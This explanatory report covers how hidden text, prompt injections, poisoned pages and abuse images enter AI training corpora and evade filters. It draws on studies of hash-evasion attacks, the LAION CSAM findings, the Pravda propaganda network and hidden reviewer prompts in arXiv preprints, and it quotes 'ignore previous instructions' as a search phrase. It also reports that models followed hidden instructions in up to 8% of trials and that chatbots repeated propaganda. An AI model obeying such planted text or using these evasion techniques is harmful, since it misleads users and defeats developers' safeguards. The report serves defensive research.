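Hidden text addressed to machines is already on the web. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion URLs from Common Crawl's October 2025 archive for instructions aimed at AI systems. They confirmed 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Site operators had written about 80% of the instructions, often to keep AI systems from using their content or to catch automated visitors. Fewer than 2% were in comments or other posts by users.

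In a slightly larger collection that included two other sources, about 70% of the instructions were in places that browsers don't display. Many of these would never reach a training corpus, because more than half of all the instructions were in HTTP headers, which a server sends alongside a page, and Resiliparse skips comments in the code. Instructions hidden by styling are more likely to get through because they sit among the page's ordinary text. The most common styling method was low contrast between the text and its background, with 2,397 cases.

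The search relied on a list of 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". A hidden sentence praising Citroen over Renault would not have matched any of them, so the study can't show how many false claims are hidden the same way.

Some website owners go further and serve crawlers whole pages not meant for visitors. A crawler tarpit generates endless linked pages to waste a crawler's time, while a data-poisoning service supplies fluent text and code with deliberate mistakes. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 564 different documents from such tools in Common Crawl, all from three addresses disclosed on Reddit. One tarpit page had reached the published FineWeb corpus. One page is negligible in a corpus that size, but it shows that text made only for crawlers can pass through a real pipeline.

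Writers may also hide text to protect their own work. *ExpShield* (2024) proposes adding invisible text to a web page to make it harder for a model to exploit the writing there. A training pipeline can't easily distinguish this from an attack, and to the developer both are unwanted changes to the data.

### How the choice of extractor changes the corpus

Common Crawl offers its archive both as source code and as already extracted plain text, in WET files. Many corpora use one or the other, and those that start from the source code need an extractor. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) lists what several well-known corpora use. The lengths in this table come from *DataComp-LM* (2024), which introduced the DCLM corpus and compared three of the options on about 900,000 pages.

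| Source of plain text | Corpora that use it | Average tokens per page |
|---|---|---|
| WET files | C4, RedPajama, Dolma | 2,824 |
| Resiliparse | DCLM, Dolma 3 (for Olmo 3) | 1,329 |
| Trafilatura | RefinedWeb, FineWeb | 1,179 |
| jusText | Nemotron-CC | Not compared |

WET files are longer mainly because they keep menus, copyright notices and other repeated material, which is why FineWeb does not use them. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that a test model trained on Trafilatura's text performed better than one trained on text from WET files.

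The size of the difference between Resiliparse and Trafilatura is less clear. Resiliparse kept about 10% more text per page in the DCLM comparison, but in *FLUX* it produced 279.4 billion tokens from a set of crawl files, while Trafilatura produced 136.7 billion from the same set. DCLM's averages leave out pages from which a tool extracted nothing, which may explain part of the disagreement. The two projects may also have used different settings.

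An extractor can discard text that every visitor sees. Li and colleagues found that jusText usually removes entire tables, while Trafilatura sometimes loses cell contents. If a page about a medicine gives safe doses in a table and someone adds a false dose in a comment, a model could be trained on the false dose but not the safe ones.

To measure how much this matters, the researchers trained models on a mix in which a fifth of the text came from pages with tables. On a test of questions about tables, the model trained on Resiliparse's text scored 11.9, compared with 3.7 for Trafilatura's and 1.6 for jusText's. The models learned very different amounts from the same pages, though the researchers couldn't separate the effect of missing text from the effect of formatting.

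The choice of text extractor also affects which pages survive filtering. Li and colleagues ran one set of crawled pages through Resiliparse, Trafilatura and jusText, then applied the same filtering and deduplication to each version. Of the pages that survived in at least one version, only 39% survived in more than one. A menu or comment section that one tool keeps and another drops can change a page's score, so a page hiding harmful content might fail the filter under one extractor but pass under another.

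The researchers suggest combining the results from all three tools, which gave them up to 71% more text with no loss of performance on standard tests. This would also give a planted passage up to three chances to get into the training data. They acknowledge that better extraction may bring in more harmful text and recommend thorough filtering as well.

In most training pipelines, the content filters run after extraction, so they score nearly the same text the model receives. This avoids the main weakness of email filters. But the corpus still includes text that never appeared on the screen, and an ordinary text filter can't detect that it was hidden. A developer could remove this text by rendering each page, but that would take an enormous amount of computing. When Khodayari and colleagues checked whether instructions were visible, they gave each page 30 seconds to load. At that rate, the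 252.6 billion documents that Olmo 3's developers started with would need about 240,000 years of browser time. The 3.15 billion that remained would need about 3,000 years, or less than four months with 10,000 browsers in parallel. That is expensive but possible, though many pages would have changed or disappeared since the crawl.

### Invisible and look-alike characters

Some characters can also make text look different from what a computer stores. Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number, includes invisible characters with ordinary uses, such as marking where a long word may break across lines. It also includes many look-alikes, such as the Latin "a" and a Cyrillic letter that is identical to it in most fonts. A blocklist that searches for exact words can miss a word that contains an invisible character or a substituted look-alike, even though the word looks normal to a person.

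Websites often leave invisible characters in place. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) describes a way to mark documents invisibly so that their owners can later check whether a model trained on them. The researchers put 130 invisible characters into posts and documents on LinkedIn, Reddit, Wikipedia and GitHub, and recovered all 130 from every site. PDFs were less reliable. The number of characters that stayed invisible and could be recovered ranged from 20 in some viewers to none in Firefox.

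Developers can delete invisible characters before filtering, but they need to make exceptions. Persian spelling uses one such character to separate letters that would otherwise join, and some emoji use another to combine several symbols into one. Deleting these characters everywhere would damage harmless text in languages where good training data is often scarce.

Look-alike letters need a different treatment. Standard Unicode normalisation converts variants such as the extra-wide letters in some East Asian text into ordinary letters, but it doesn't change a Cyrillic letter into the Latin letter it resembles, because the two belong to different alphabets. A developer can catch these substitutions by checking words that mix alphabets against a table of look-alikes. Applying the table to all text would corrupt ordinary Russian.

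Clean-up also has to happen before the filters run. If a pipeline cleans text after filtering, a blocklist checks the disguised word but the model trains on the repaired one. If the pipeline never cleans the text, the model trains on the same disguised spelling the blocklist checked, which probably makes the passage harder to learn from.

PDFs can hide text in a way that no character clean-up would fix. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) describes fonts that display one letter while the file stores another, so the extracted text differs from the page even though every stored character is normal. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) proposes a system that would catch this by comparing the stored text with the displayed page. The system treats any mismatch as a sign of tampering and sends it to a person. It also strips white text and several invisible characters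 from manuscripts.

### Instructions hidden in research papers

Manuscript checks of this kind became more urgent in July 2025, when the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers were hiding instructions to AI reviewers in their preprints. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) identified 18 such manuscripts on the preprint server arXiv. Their authors used white text or tiny fonts to hide instructions that ranged from a demand for a positive review to a detailed scheme for evaluating the paper. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one of the prompts and found no clear effect, since the model already reviewed the paper favourably without it. Some publishers, such as Springer Nature, allow limited use of AI in peer review, while Elsevier prohibits it.

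These instructions are meant to influence a model that is reviewing the paper. If a developer later trains a model on the same paper, the model learns to predict the hidden sentence like any other text and doesn't carry it out. The model might still learn something from the sentence, but one request for a good review is unlikely to have much influence among billions of documents.

Plain text can make hidden instructions harder for a model to recognise. In 5,200 trials, Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise web pages containing such instructions. When given plain text, the models followed the instructions in up to 8% of trials, and the smaller models were the most susceptible. When the input preserved the page's structure, the rate fell to between 0.2 and 1.1%. A safety filter that runs after text extraction also lacks these structural clues.

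## What does matching against known harmful images catch and miss?

A developer can also compare each item with a list of known harmful material. The filter then only has to check for a match, not judge what an image shows or how a sentence reads. Companies use this method mostly to find images of child sexual abuse. Child-protection organisations can't hand out the images themselves, so they share fingerprints of them, called hashes.

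### Exact and approximate fingerprints

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file's exact contents, and changing a single pixel changes it completely. Two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical, so checking images against a list of hashes of known harmful images hardly ever flags an innocent one. But websites constantly resize and compress pictures, and each new copy has a hash that isn't on the list.

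A perceptual hash changes only slightly when the picture does, so a resized copy's hash is close to the original's. PhotoDNA is the most widely used system. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) reports that over 70 companies use it. Microsoft hasn't fully disclosed how PhotoDNA works, but *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* (Steinebach, 2024) pieces together a likely description from public information.

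| System | Maker | What the fingerprint records | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA | Microsoft, 2009 | Changes in brightness within 36 overlapping squares of a tiny grey copy | 144 numbers (1,152 bits) |
| PDQ | Meta, 2019 | Which broad patterns of light and dark are stronger than the median | 256 bits |
| NeuralHash | Apple, 2021 | A neural network's summary of the image, reduced to ones and zeros | 96 bits |

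To compare two fingerprints made of bits, a program counts the positions where they differ. It reports a match if the count is no higher than a chosen threshold. Suppose the list contains an image with the invented 16-bit fingerprint 1011 0010 1110 0101, and four other images arrive:

| Image | Fingerprint | Differing bits | Threshold 2 | Threshold 4 | Threshold 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy saved at lower quality | 1011 0110 1110 0101 | 1 | Caught | Caught | Caught |
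| More heavily edited copy | 1001 0110 1100 0111 | 4 | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Innocent beach photo | 1010 1010 0100 0111 | 5 | Passes | Passes | Wrongly flagged |
| Innocent cat photo | 0110 1011 0100 0001 | 8 | Passes | Passes | Passes |

A threshold of 4 sorts these images perfectly, but it would do badly on a larger collection. If innocent images had random fingerprints, the chance of one falling within T bits of the listed image would be:

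(number of 16-bit fingerprints that differ in T places or fewer) / 2^16

The rate of chance matches is 0.2% at a threshold of 2, 3.8% at 4 and 10.5% at 5. Longer fingerprints make these matches much rarer, while a longer list of known harmful images gives every innocent image more opportunities to match.

The same trade-off applies to PhotoDNA, although its fingerprints use larger numbers and need a different measure of distance. Steinebach re-saved 2,000 photographs with ordinary compression. PhotoDNA recognised about 48% of the copies at a threshold of 50, 76% at a threshold of 75, and 91% at a threshold of 100. He knew of no official threshold, so its users have to choose their own.

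McKeown and Buchanan (2023) noted that there seemed to be few public evaluations of perceptual hashes, although companies had matched files by content for decades. Steinebach cites a claim that PhotoDNA wrongly flags fewer than one image in a trillion and misses fewer than 2% of known images. He attributes the claim to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of abuse material in the United States. He suspects that the false-alarm figure rests partly on mathematical assumptions and may be unrealistically low.

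### Copies altered to avoid a match

Steinebach distinguishes robustness, the ability to cope with changes images undergo in normal use, from security, the ability to cope with someone trying to defeat the system. Designers of perceptual hashes have mostly aimed for robustness. PDQ's makers said it was for "non-adversarially" altered images, and *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019), an early evaluation, found that it performed nearly perfectly on resized and converted images.

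Deliberate alteration is much harder for hash matching to handle. In *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021) tested PDQ and four simpler hashes at three thresholds each. They ran 10,000 attacks on each hash, and the altered image failed to match its original in every case but one. Most of the changes were too small to notice, even at the loosest thresholds.

The researchers were studying proposals to scan private messages on people's phones. They assumed an attacker could look up any image's fingerprint as often as necessary. Someone posting images for a crawler to collect would need a copy of the hashing program to do the same.

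A looser threshold makes evasion harder but flags a huge number of innocent images. Using a list of 100,000 images, Jain and colleagues estimated this number for WhatsApp, whose users shared about 4.5 billion images a day in 2017. The last column of this table shows the number for a training set of 5.8 billion images at the same rates.

| PDQ threshold (differing bits out of 256) | Innocent images flagged | WhatsApp, per day | Training set of 5.8 billion |
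|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.02% | 1 million | 1.3 million |
| 85 | 2.9% | 130 million | 170 million |
| 90 | 36% | 1.6 billion | 2.1 billion |

Even at the strictest setting, a threshold of 70, about one in 5,000 innocent images matched something on the list. If PDQ's bits were like coin tosses, the rate would be less than one in a million. The measured rate is probably higher because real photographs resemble one another much more than random patterns do.

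Real lists can also be much longer. When the researchers increased theirs to 500,000 images, PDQ's false-positive rate at the strictest setting rose to 0.11%. At the loosest setting, 23% of the altered images still got past the longer list.

Adding altered copies to the list would do little to help. Jain and colleagues altered each of 100 images in 50 different ways and found that the resulting fingerprints were typically about as far apart as the matching threshold. Listing one altered copy would therefore not reliably catch another.

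Some newer hashes are more reliable under ordinary editing. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) tests DinoHash against NeuralHash on a million images and finds that DinoHash recognises edited copies significantly more often. DinoHash's false-positive rate was too small to measure directly, so the researchers estimated it from a formula. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) proposes a way to make neural-network hashes harder to evade deliberately without retraining the networks.

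### Innocent images that match

An attacker can also make a harmless image match the list. In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) used 20,580 dog photographs as a stand-in for a list of illegal images. They altered 10,000 unrelated pictures, and 90.8% got exactly the same NeuralHash fingerprint as one of the dog photographs. The changes were often hard to see, though some pictures had conspicuous patches of colour.

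In *Squint Hard Enough*, Prokos, Fendley and colleagues (2023) showed that PhotoDNA and PDQ can produce false matches too, by efficiently creating a variant of one image that matched the hash of another. They also investigated images that avoid detection, and concluded that existing hash functions were probably not robust enough for scanning encrypted messages.

An attacker could keep chosen harmless images out of a developer's training data by forcing them to match known harmful ones. Struppek and colleagues also warn that large numbers of false alarms could overwhelm the people who review flagged images.

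Different images can also match without anyone altering them. If 96-bit fingerprints were random, a matching pair would become likely only after about 2^48 (281 trillion) images. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) restricted their search to human faces and found several pairs of different images with identical NeuralHash fingerprints after only 2^16 (about 65,500) evaluations. For PhotoDNA, they found near-matches after roughly 25,000 to 131,000 evaluations, depending on the threshold.

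A collection of 65,500 images contains more than two billion pairs, and the researchers found matches in only a few of them, though still vastly more than random fingerprints would produce. These numbers don't give the chance that a particular family photo will match a list. The researchers also found that NeuralHash often gave different fingerprints to images that should have shared one.

Apple proposed using NeuralHash to check photos on people's devices before they uploaded them to its cloud service. It said there was little risk of wrongly flagging an account because the system would act only after several matches. After researchers found NeuralHash in a released version of Apple's phone software, the company called this "expected behavior", according to Jain and colleagues. Apple later withdrew the proposal after criticism of its privacy and security, but Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel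 report that NeuralHash is still on all Apple devices, for a purpose the company hasn't disclosed.

Amazon has found many false matches in training data. In a letter to US Senator Charles Grassley, Amazon (2026) reported that its scans of public web data flagged 1,098,047 items as possible child sexual abuse material in 2025. It removed them all before training and reported them to NCMEC. Human reviewers later confirmed only 4,376 of them, or about one in 250.

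Amazon chose to accept many false positives. A company spokesperson says in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026) that Amazon used an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything. The letter doesn't include the number of files Amazon scanned, so the share of innocent files it flagged isn't clear.

Losing a million harmless files probably matters little to a developer with billions. The reports were a much bigger problem for NCMEC, which received more than a million AI-related reports that year, mostly from Amazon, up from 67,000 the year before. NCMEC also complained that no one could act on Amazon's reports because they gave too little information about where the material came from. Amazon has since retracted the false reports and, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee, now has people review matches from the public web before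 reporting them.

### The LAION-5B dataset

Matching can also find harmful images that other filters have let through. LAION-5B, released by the nonprofit LAION, was a set of about 5.8 billion links to captioned images on the web. Developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. LAION took the links from Common Crawl and filtered them with keywords and a classifier that estimated what each image showed.

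David Thiel, the chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, led an investigation of the dataset in late 2023. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse material (CSAM), along with new ones that outside organisations verified. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reported a total of 3,226 suspected images, 1,008 of which outside organisations had validated.

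Thiel described the search in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. His team began with the entries most likely to be illegal and submitted their web addresses to PhotoDNA, which fetched the images and checked them against its list, so the researchers didn't have to download or view any of them. Staff at the Canadian Centre for Child Protection examined the matches and discarded the false ones.

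The team then looked for entries related to the confirmed images and found hundreds of thousands more candidates to check with PhotoDNA. A classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn helped find images that were not on any list, and the Canadian centre examined its top results. Finally, the team compared NCMEC's cryptographic hashes with the exact fingerprints already stored in the dataset. This found more known images, though Thiel noted that this method would miss any copy that had been changed even slightly.

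The search covered over 32 million entries, less than 1% of the dataset, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). About 30% of the links the team checked no longer worked, so developers who had downloaded the images earlier may have trained on material that nobody could now check. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the true number could be two to five times what his team had found.

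He thought LAION could have removed all the known images while assembling the dataset if it had consulted a child-safety organisation. LAION withdrew the dataset as soon as it learned of the findings. In its account of the clean-up, LAION (2024) accepted that its filters had let illegal material through. It also complained that it had heard about the findings from the press only a day before publication, which delayed its response.

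LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. The Canadian centre and the UK's Internet Watch Foundation had supplied about 16 million hashes of known images and web addresses, and Thiel supplied more. LAION compared these with hashes it had calculated in 2023 to protect the dataset against poisoning, so its staff never had to open the suspected links. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 from Stanford's investigation.

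ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Thiel praised the clean-up but argued that the next step was to withdraw models trained on the old data. Removing a link from a dataset does not change a model already trained on the image.

### Material that nobody has listed

LAION called 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on the number of links to suspected abuse images known to its partners, and argued that this refuted much higher estimates. Many of the links were probably dead, so the figure may well overstate how many still led to known images. But it doesn't measure how many illegal images were in the dataset altogether, because LAION matched exact hashes, which would miss a resized copy at a new address, and the partners' lists contained only what they had found by July 2024.

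A looser threshold for matching perceptual hashes could catch more altered copies, but the list would still lack images that nobody has reported. Steinebach notes that finding new material requires a classifier, which brings back the errors of judging images by their contents. For Re-LAION-5B, LAION also removed about 65 million entries that a classifier had scored as very likely to be unsafe and that keyword filters had flagged, or about 29,000 for every link it removed by matching hashes. LAION didn't inspect them all, so nobody knows how many were harmful.

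Known material can also remain for years in a dataset that nobody checks. In 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported finding abuse images in another dataset, which had been available for download since June 2019. Developers have to check old datasets again as the lists of known images grow.

### Matching text

Text filters can use exact or approximate matching too. The exact deduplication stage in Olmo 3's pipeline removes identical pages, but a single added comma makes a page count as different. Near-duplicate detection allows for small changes by comparing the short runs of words in two documents:

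similarity = runs that appear in both documents / runs that appear in either document

A large corpus has too many pages to compare every pair this way, so developers often use a method called MinHash, which gives each page a short fingerprint. The share of entries that two fingerprints have in common estimates how similar the pages are, so MinHash works rather like a perceptual hash for text.

This comparison can easily miss a spliced passage. Suppose a developer has a list of known false medical claims, and someone adds a 100-word claim from the list to the end of a 1,900-word recipe page. The claim contains 96 runs of five words, and the combined page contains 1,996. If no run appears twice, the similarity between the claim and the page is 96 / 1,996, or about 5%, even though the page contains the whole claim. To catch it, the developer would have to measure the share of the claim's runs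 that appear in the page, which is 100%.

The combined page is also 95% similar to a clean copy of the same recipe. A near-duplicate filter would probably treat the two as copies and keep only one. Since the filter measures overlap, not harm, it could discard the clean page and keep the poisoned one.

Rewording a passage can defeat either measure. Developers already face this problem with benchmarks, the test questions they use to measure a model's abilities. If the questions appear in the training data, a model can score well by remembering the answers, so developers look for runs of words that the test and the training data share, and remove the matching text.

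A test might ask, "A farmer keeps 12 hens, and each lays 5 eggs a week. How many eggs does the farmer collect in four weeks?" A web page might ask, "Twelve chickens produce five eggs apiece every seven days. What is the total after 28 days?" The answer to both is 240, but the questions have no two consecutive words in common. An overlap check would miss the rephrased question, and a model that learned its answer could score higher on the test without getting better at arithmetic.

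Searching for shorter runs wouldn't catch this question, and it would flag large numbers of harmless pages with phrases like "how many". The developer could use a model that compares sentences by meaning, but would then have to choose another threshold. A loose threshold might remove ordinary arithmetic exercises about hens and eggs, while a strict one would miss questions that someone had reworded more freely.

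An attacker can reword a planted claim in the same way. Most of the preference claims in Graf and colleagues' experiment survived paraphrasing, so a claim can keep its meaning without the wording that a list would match. Some websites generate new poisoned text for every request, so there is no fixed fingerprint to list.

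## How do attacks on training corpora differ from attacks on human readers?

A spammer has to get a message past a filter and then persuade a person to act on it. Someone who plants text in a training corpus also has to get it past filters, but the text then has to change the model trained on it. This difference affects how the attacker writes, how many copies the attack needs, and whether anyone can undo the damage. Researchers have measured some of these effects and only argued for others.

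### What the text has to do

Padding a spam message can put off the person the spammer needs to convince. Jorgensen and colleagues note that spammers usually add good words at the beginning or end of a message so that the advertisement stays legible. This observation doesn't show how many customers spammers lose by padding.

A model trains on every token that the pipeline keeps, so a false claim doesn't have to hold its attention as it would a human reader's. Experiments by Graf and colleagues partly support this. They planted claims in chat transcripts, in questions and answers marked Q and A, and in plain text without labels. At 0.1% of training tokens, each format raised their largest model's preference for the attacker's choice by 18 to 19 percentage points before fine-tuning. All the text was fluent, however, so the experiments don't show whether a model learns as well from a claim broken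 up by unrelated words.

Text meant for a training corpus has to be readable to a crawler, and some pages that people can read are not. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from DFRLab, an Atlantic Council research group that studies influence operations, describes the example of Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms. Glassbridge runs websites that carry Chinese state media under other names. The pages look modern in a browser, but they load their articles with scripts that Common Crawl doesn't run. The researchers found no article text in any of the archived copies they spot-checked.

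Spam can be profitable even when almost everyone ignores it. Jorgensen and colleagues cite an estimate that a spammer selling a $50 product could make $25,000 from a response rate of 0.001%. If the whole price is profit, that means 500 buyers from 50 million messages. Each sale earns the spammer the same amount, regardless of how many other people buy.

An attacker who poisons a training corpus needs many copies to survive the pipeline, because a handful may have no effect. Graf and colleagues estimate the number of attempts required as n / p, where n is the number of poisoned pages the attacker wants in the corpus and p is the chance that one attempt places a page there. At their estimated p of 0.13%, placing 250 pages, which was enough to plant a backdoor in one set of experiments, would take about 190,000 attempts. They simulated the attempts, so the estimate may miss obstacles such as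 a website's protection against bots. But a successful attack can affect answers to everyone who uses the model.

### Feedback and correction

A spammer can quickly find out what gets through. In the Hotmail experiments, testing words against the maximum entropy filter cut the padding from at least 149 words to nine. Jorgensen and colleagues point out that this requires user access to the filter, which a spammer doesn't always have.

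A corpus attacker has to wait for a developer to collect the page, train a model on it and release the model. But the attacker can rehearse. Graf and colleagues assume that anyone can run published filters on a draft before posting it. The developers of Olmo, DCLM and FineWeb share their filtering tools and name their data sources, which helps other researchers but also lets attackers practise. Anyone can search Common Crawl's archive, so a website's owner can check which of its pages the crawler has saved. Graf and colleagues leave it to later work to measure how much an attacker would gain from the tools.

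Attacks on training corpora also take longer to correct. An email recipient can report a bad message, and the provider can then block other copies. Graf and colleagues describe training datasets as too large for people to scrutinise, and warn that repairing a poisoned model may mean retraining it from scratch. DFRLab calls a full retrain the only fix once harmful content is in a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

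That is too strong as a general rule, because how hard a model is to correct depends on what the attacker has planted. In Graf and colleagues' two largest models, ordinary fine-tuning on examples unrelated to the poison removed more than 85% of the planted preference. But they also cite research in which backdoors survived both fine-tuning and safety training, so developers can't always count on fine-tuning to work.

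### A claim about cars under a recipe

The recipient of a phishing email can act on it right away, but a passage planted in training data has to affect the model's output much later, when a user asks about the passage's subject. If the Citroen comment appears in the training data only under a lentil soup recipe, the model might learn it as the kind of thing people write under recipes. The comment might then have little influence on a conversation about cars.

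This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Graf and colleagues tested each pretrained model in the format it had learned from, so their results can't show how well a claim would carry over from a recipe page.

The tests after fine-tuning weakly suggest that context matters. All the questions were in a chat format, and the largest model retained a shift of 2.6 points from the chat transcripts and 2.2 from the Q and A text, but none from the unlabelled text. A claim may carry over better from text that already looks like a conversation. But the smallest model retained the most from the unlabelled text, and the formats differed by only a few points.

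### What stays the same

Both kinds of attack work because a filter measures something other than what causes the harm. A word-based spam filter measures vocabulary, so it can miss fraud written in ordinary words. A quality filter measures how well a page reads, so it can miss false claims that are well written.

Blocklists of websites have the same weakness. In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) asked trained coders to label 2,183 search results in nine languages by whether they supported recurring Russian propaganda narratives. A blocklist missed most of the documents that supported them, because such material also appears on mainstream sites. Analysing the text itself worked better, but the strongest language model reached an F1 score of only 0.73. Smaller models often mistook a page about a narrative for one that endorsed it.

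Repetition is also a risk for both kinds of attacker. An email provider can recognise a campaign when thousands of messages share the same text, and a training pipeline can remove pages that repeat one another. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that compares runs of five words. It marks a paragraph as a duplicate if more than half of its runs have appeared before, and a whole document if more than half of its paragraphs are duplicates. The developers ran this filter across the entire dataset for most of the model's 34 languages. The English data was too large for it, so they relied on whatever duplicate removal the makers of the original datasets had done.

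Duplicate detection limits some attackers much more than others. When Graf and colleagues added a document-level duplicate filter to their pipeline, planted comments survived at the same rate, presumably because each comment was on a different page. The filter is more likely to catch an article copied to a hundred websites. Translating the article avoids this, since comparing runs of words can't match a German version with an English one.

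### The Pravda network

The most disputed real case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites unrelated to the older outlet of that name. The French agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024. It mostly republishes other people's work. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes about 150 sites that collect material from sources including Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Pplware's *Desinformação pró-Rússia "engana" chatbots de IA* gives later figures of 370 sites and about six million articles in 2025.

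The Pravda network's sites are an imperfect example of hidden content, because they don't hide the propaganda among harmless material and a developer can block whole domains. Wikipedia articles that cite these sites are a closer example. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports that Wikipedia contributors regularly cited Pravda sites as sources, so the network's claims can reach a corpus inside pages that no sensible developer would block.

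Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, claim that a Moscow-based news network is trying to influence AI models, not human readers. They work for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. The American Sunlight Project had issued a similar warning the month before and named the practice "LLM grooming", after large language models. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, its researchers were more cautious about motive and wrote only of a "potential intent".

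The sites seem poorly designed for people. The Decoder reports that one had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Katharina Bews, a data journalist at the German broadcaster NDR, analysed hundreds of thousands of articles from the German version and concluded that they were mainly for chatbots. According to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, the material included invented stories and translation errors, and about 80% of its sources were Telegram channels. DFRLab adds that the English site gives crawlers a directory of its pages, which makes the whole site easy to collect.

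This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't settle what the owners intend. A website can have few readers because it is bad at attracting them, and many ordinary sites publish a directory for crawlers so that search engines will list their pages. Sadeghi and Blachez also quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told Russian officials that pushing their narratives could "change worldwide AI", but he had an obvious reason to impress them. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, point out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

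### Do chatbots repeat it?

In its March 2025 audit, NewsGuard questioned ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods in 33% of their answers. Seven chatbots cited Pravda articles directly, according to Nukta.

Alyukov and colleagues got a much lower figure in their peer-reviewed reply. On 22 April 2025, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, using four separate instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Pravda links appeared in 34 answers (8%), almost all from Copilot, but only four answers used the links to support a false claim.

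Whether an answer linked to Pravda depended heavily on the type of question. Of the 34 answers with Pravda links, 20 came from the researchers' own questions about obscure details, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological laboratories in Armenia, and 14 came from five questions based on NewsGuard's audit. None came from the three questions about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. Alyukov and colleagues attribute the pattern to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published so little that a search turns up mostly poor ones.

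They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions or its scoring scheme. They thought it had relied on obscure questions designed to get around the chatbots' safeguards, and they objected that it had grouped answers that repeated a false claim with answers that flagged the claim as disinformation.

The reply is better evidence of when chatbots cite the network than of the network's purpose. A group that republishes millions of articles will fill some data voids whether or not it means to, so data voids and deliberate manipulation can both be part of the explanation. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign could target such gaps, but they argue that Pravda would then concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas it translates pro-Kremlin material of every kind. They also accept that their sample was small and that they couldn't rule out that the chatbots had made up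 some answers.

Neither audit shows that the network has poisoned any model's training data. A chatbot with live web search adds the pages it finds to its input and writes an answer from them, without changing the model's weights. A false article can therefore affect answers soon after it appears online, and the company running the chatbot can block the site without retraining the model. Sadeghi and Blachez describe the target as the chatbots' "retrieved data". In remarks reported by Mezha, Sadeghi linked a rise in false answers during 2025 to the use of real-time search results.

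### Follow-up tests in 2026

Several groups have tested chatbots since then. NewsGuard ran a new test of Pravda narratives in January 2026, which Pplware describes, and its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) covers a broader test from the same month. It also helped with the experiment in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports the results of a study by the think tank Demos of claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda organisation under EU sanctions. The newest test is in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) by GDI, a group that monitors disinformation online.

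| Test | Subject of the questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, as reported by Pplware | Five false narratives from the Pravda network | Chatbots repeated them in half of cases |
| NewsGuard | Ten false claims in the news | Chatbots repeated them in over 28% of cases |
| NPR | Fifteen false narratives from Russia, China and Iran | Chatbots debunked them about three-quarters of the time |
| Demos, as reported by InternetUA | Claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice | About one answer in six supported the claims, and 52% rebutted them |
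| GDI | Contested or false claims with little or no mainstream coverage | Two models repeated them in about 70% of answers |

NewsGuard's figure rose from 33% in its first Pravda test to 50% in its second, but five narratives are too few to establish a trend. GDI's high figure fits the data-void explanation, since GDI chose subjects that reliable outlets had barely covered. It doesn't prove that explanation, because the test had no matching set of well-covered subjects.

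A model can repeat a claim without endorsing it. When GDI asked whether Russia had taken control of the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude Sonnet 5 attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it could find no independent confirmation. Mistral Large's eight answers to the same question ranged from saying there was no evidence to presenting the capture as fact. Over the whole test, Mistral treated the claim as fact in 48% of its repetitions, compared with 28% for Claude.

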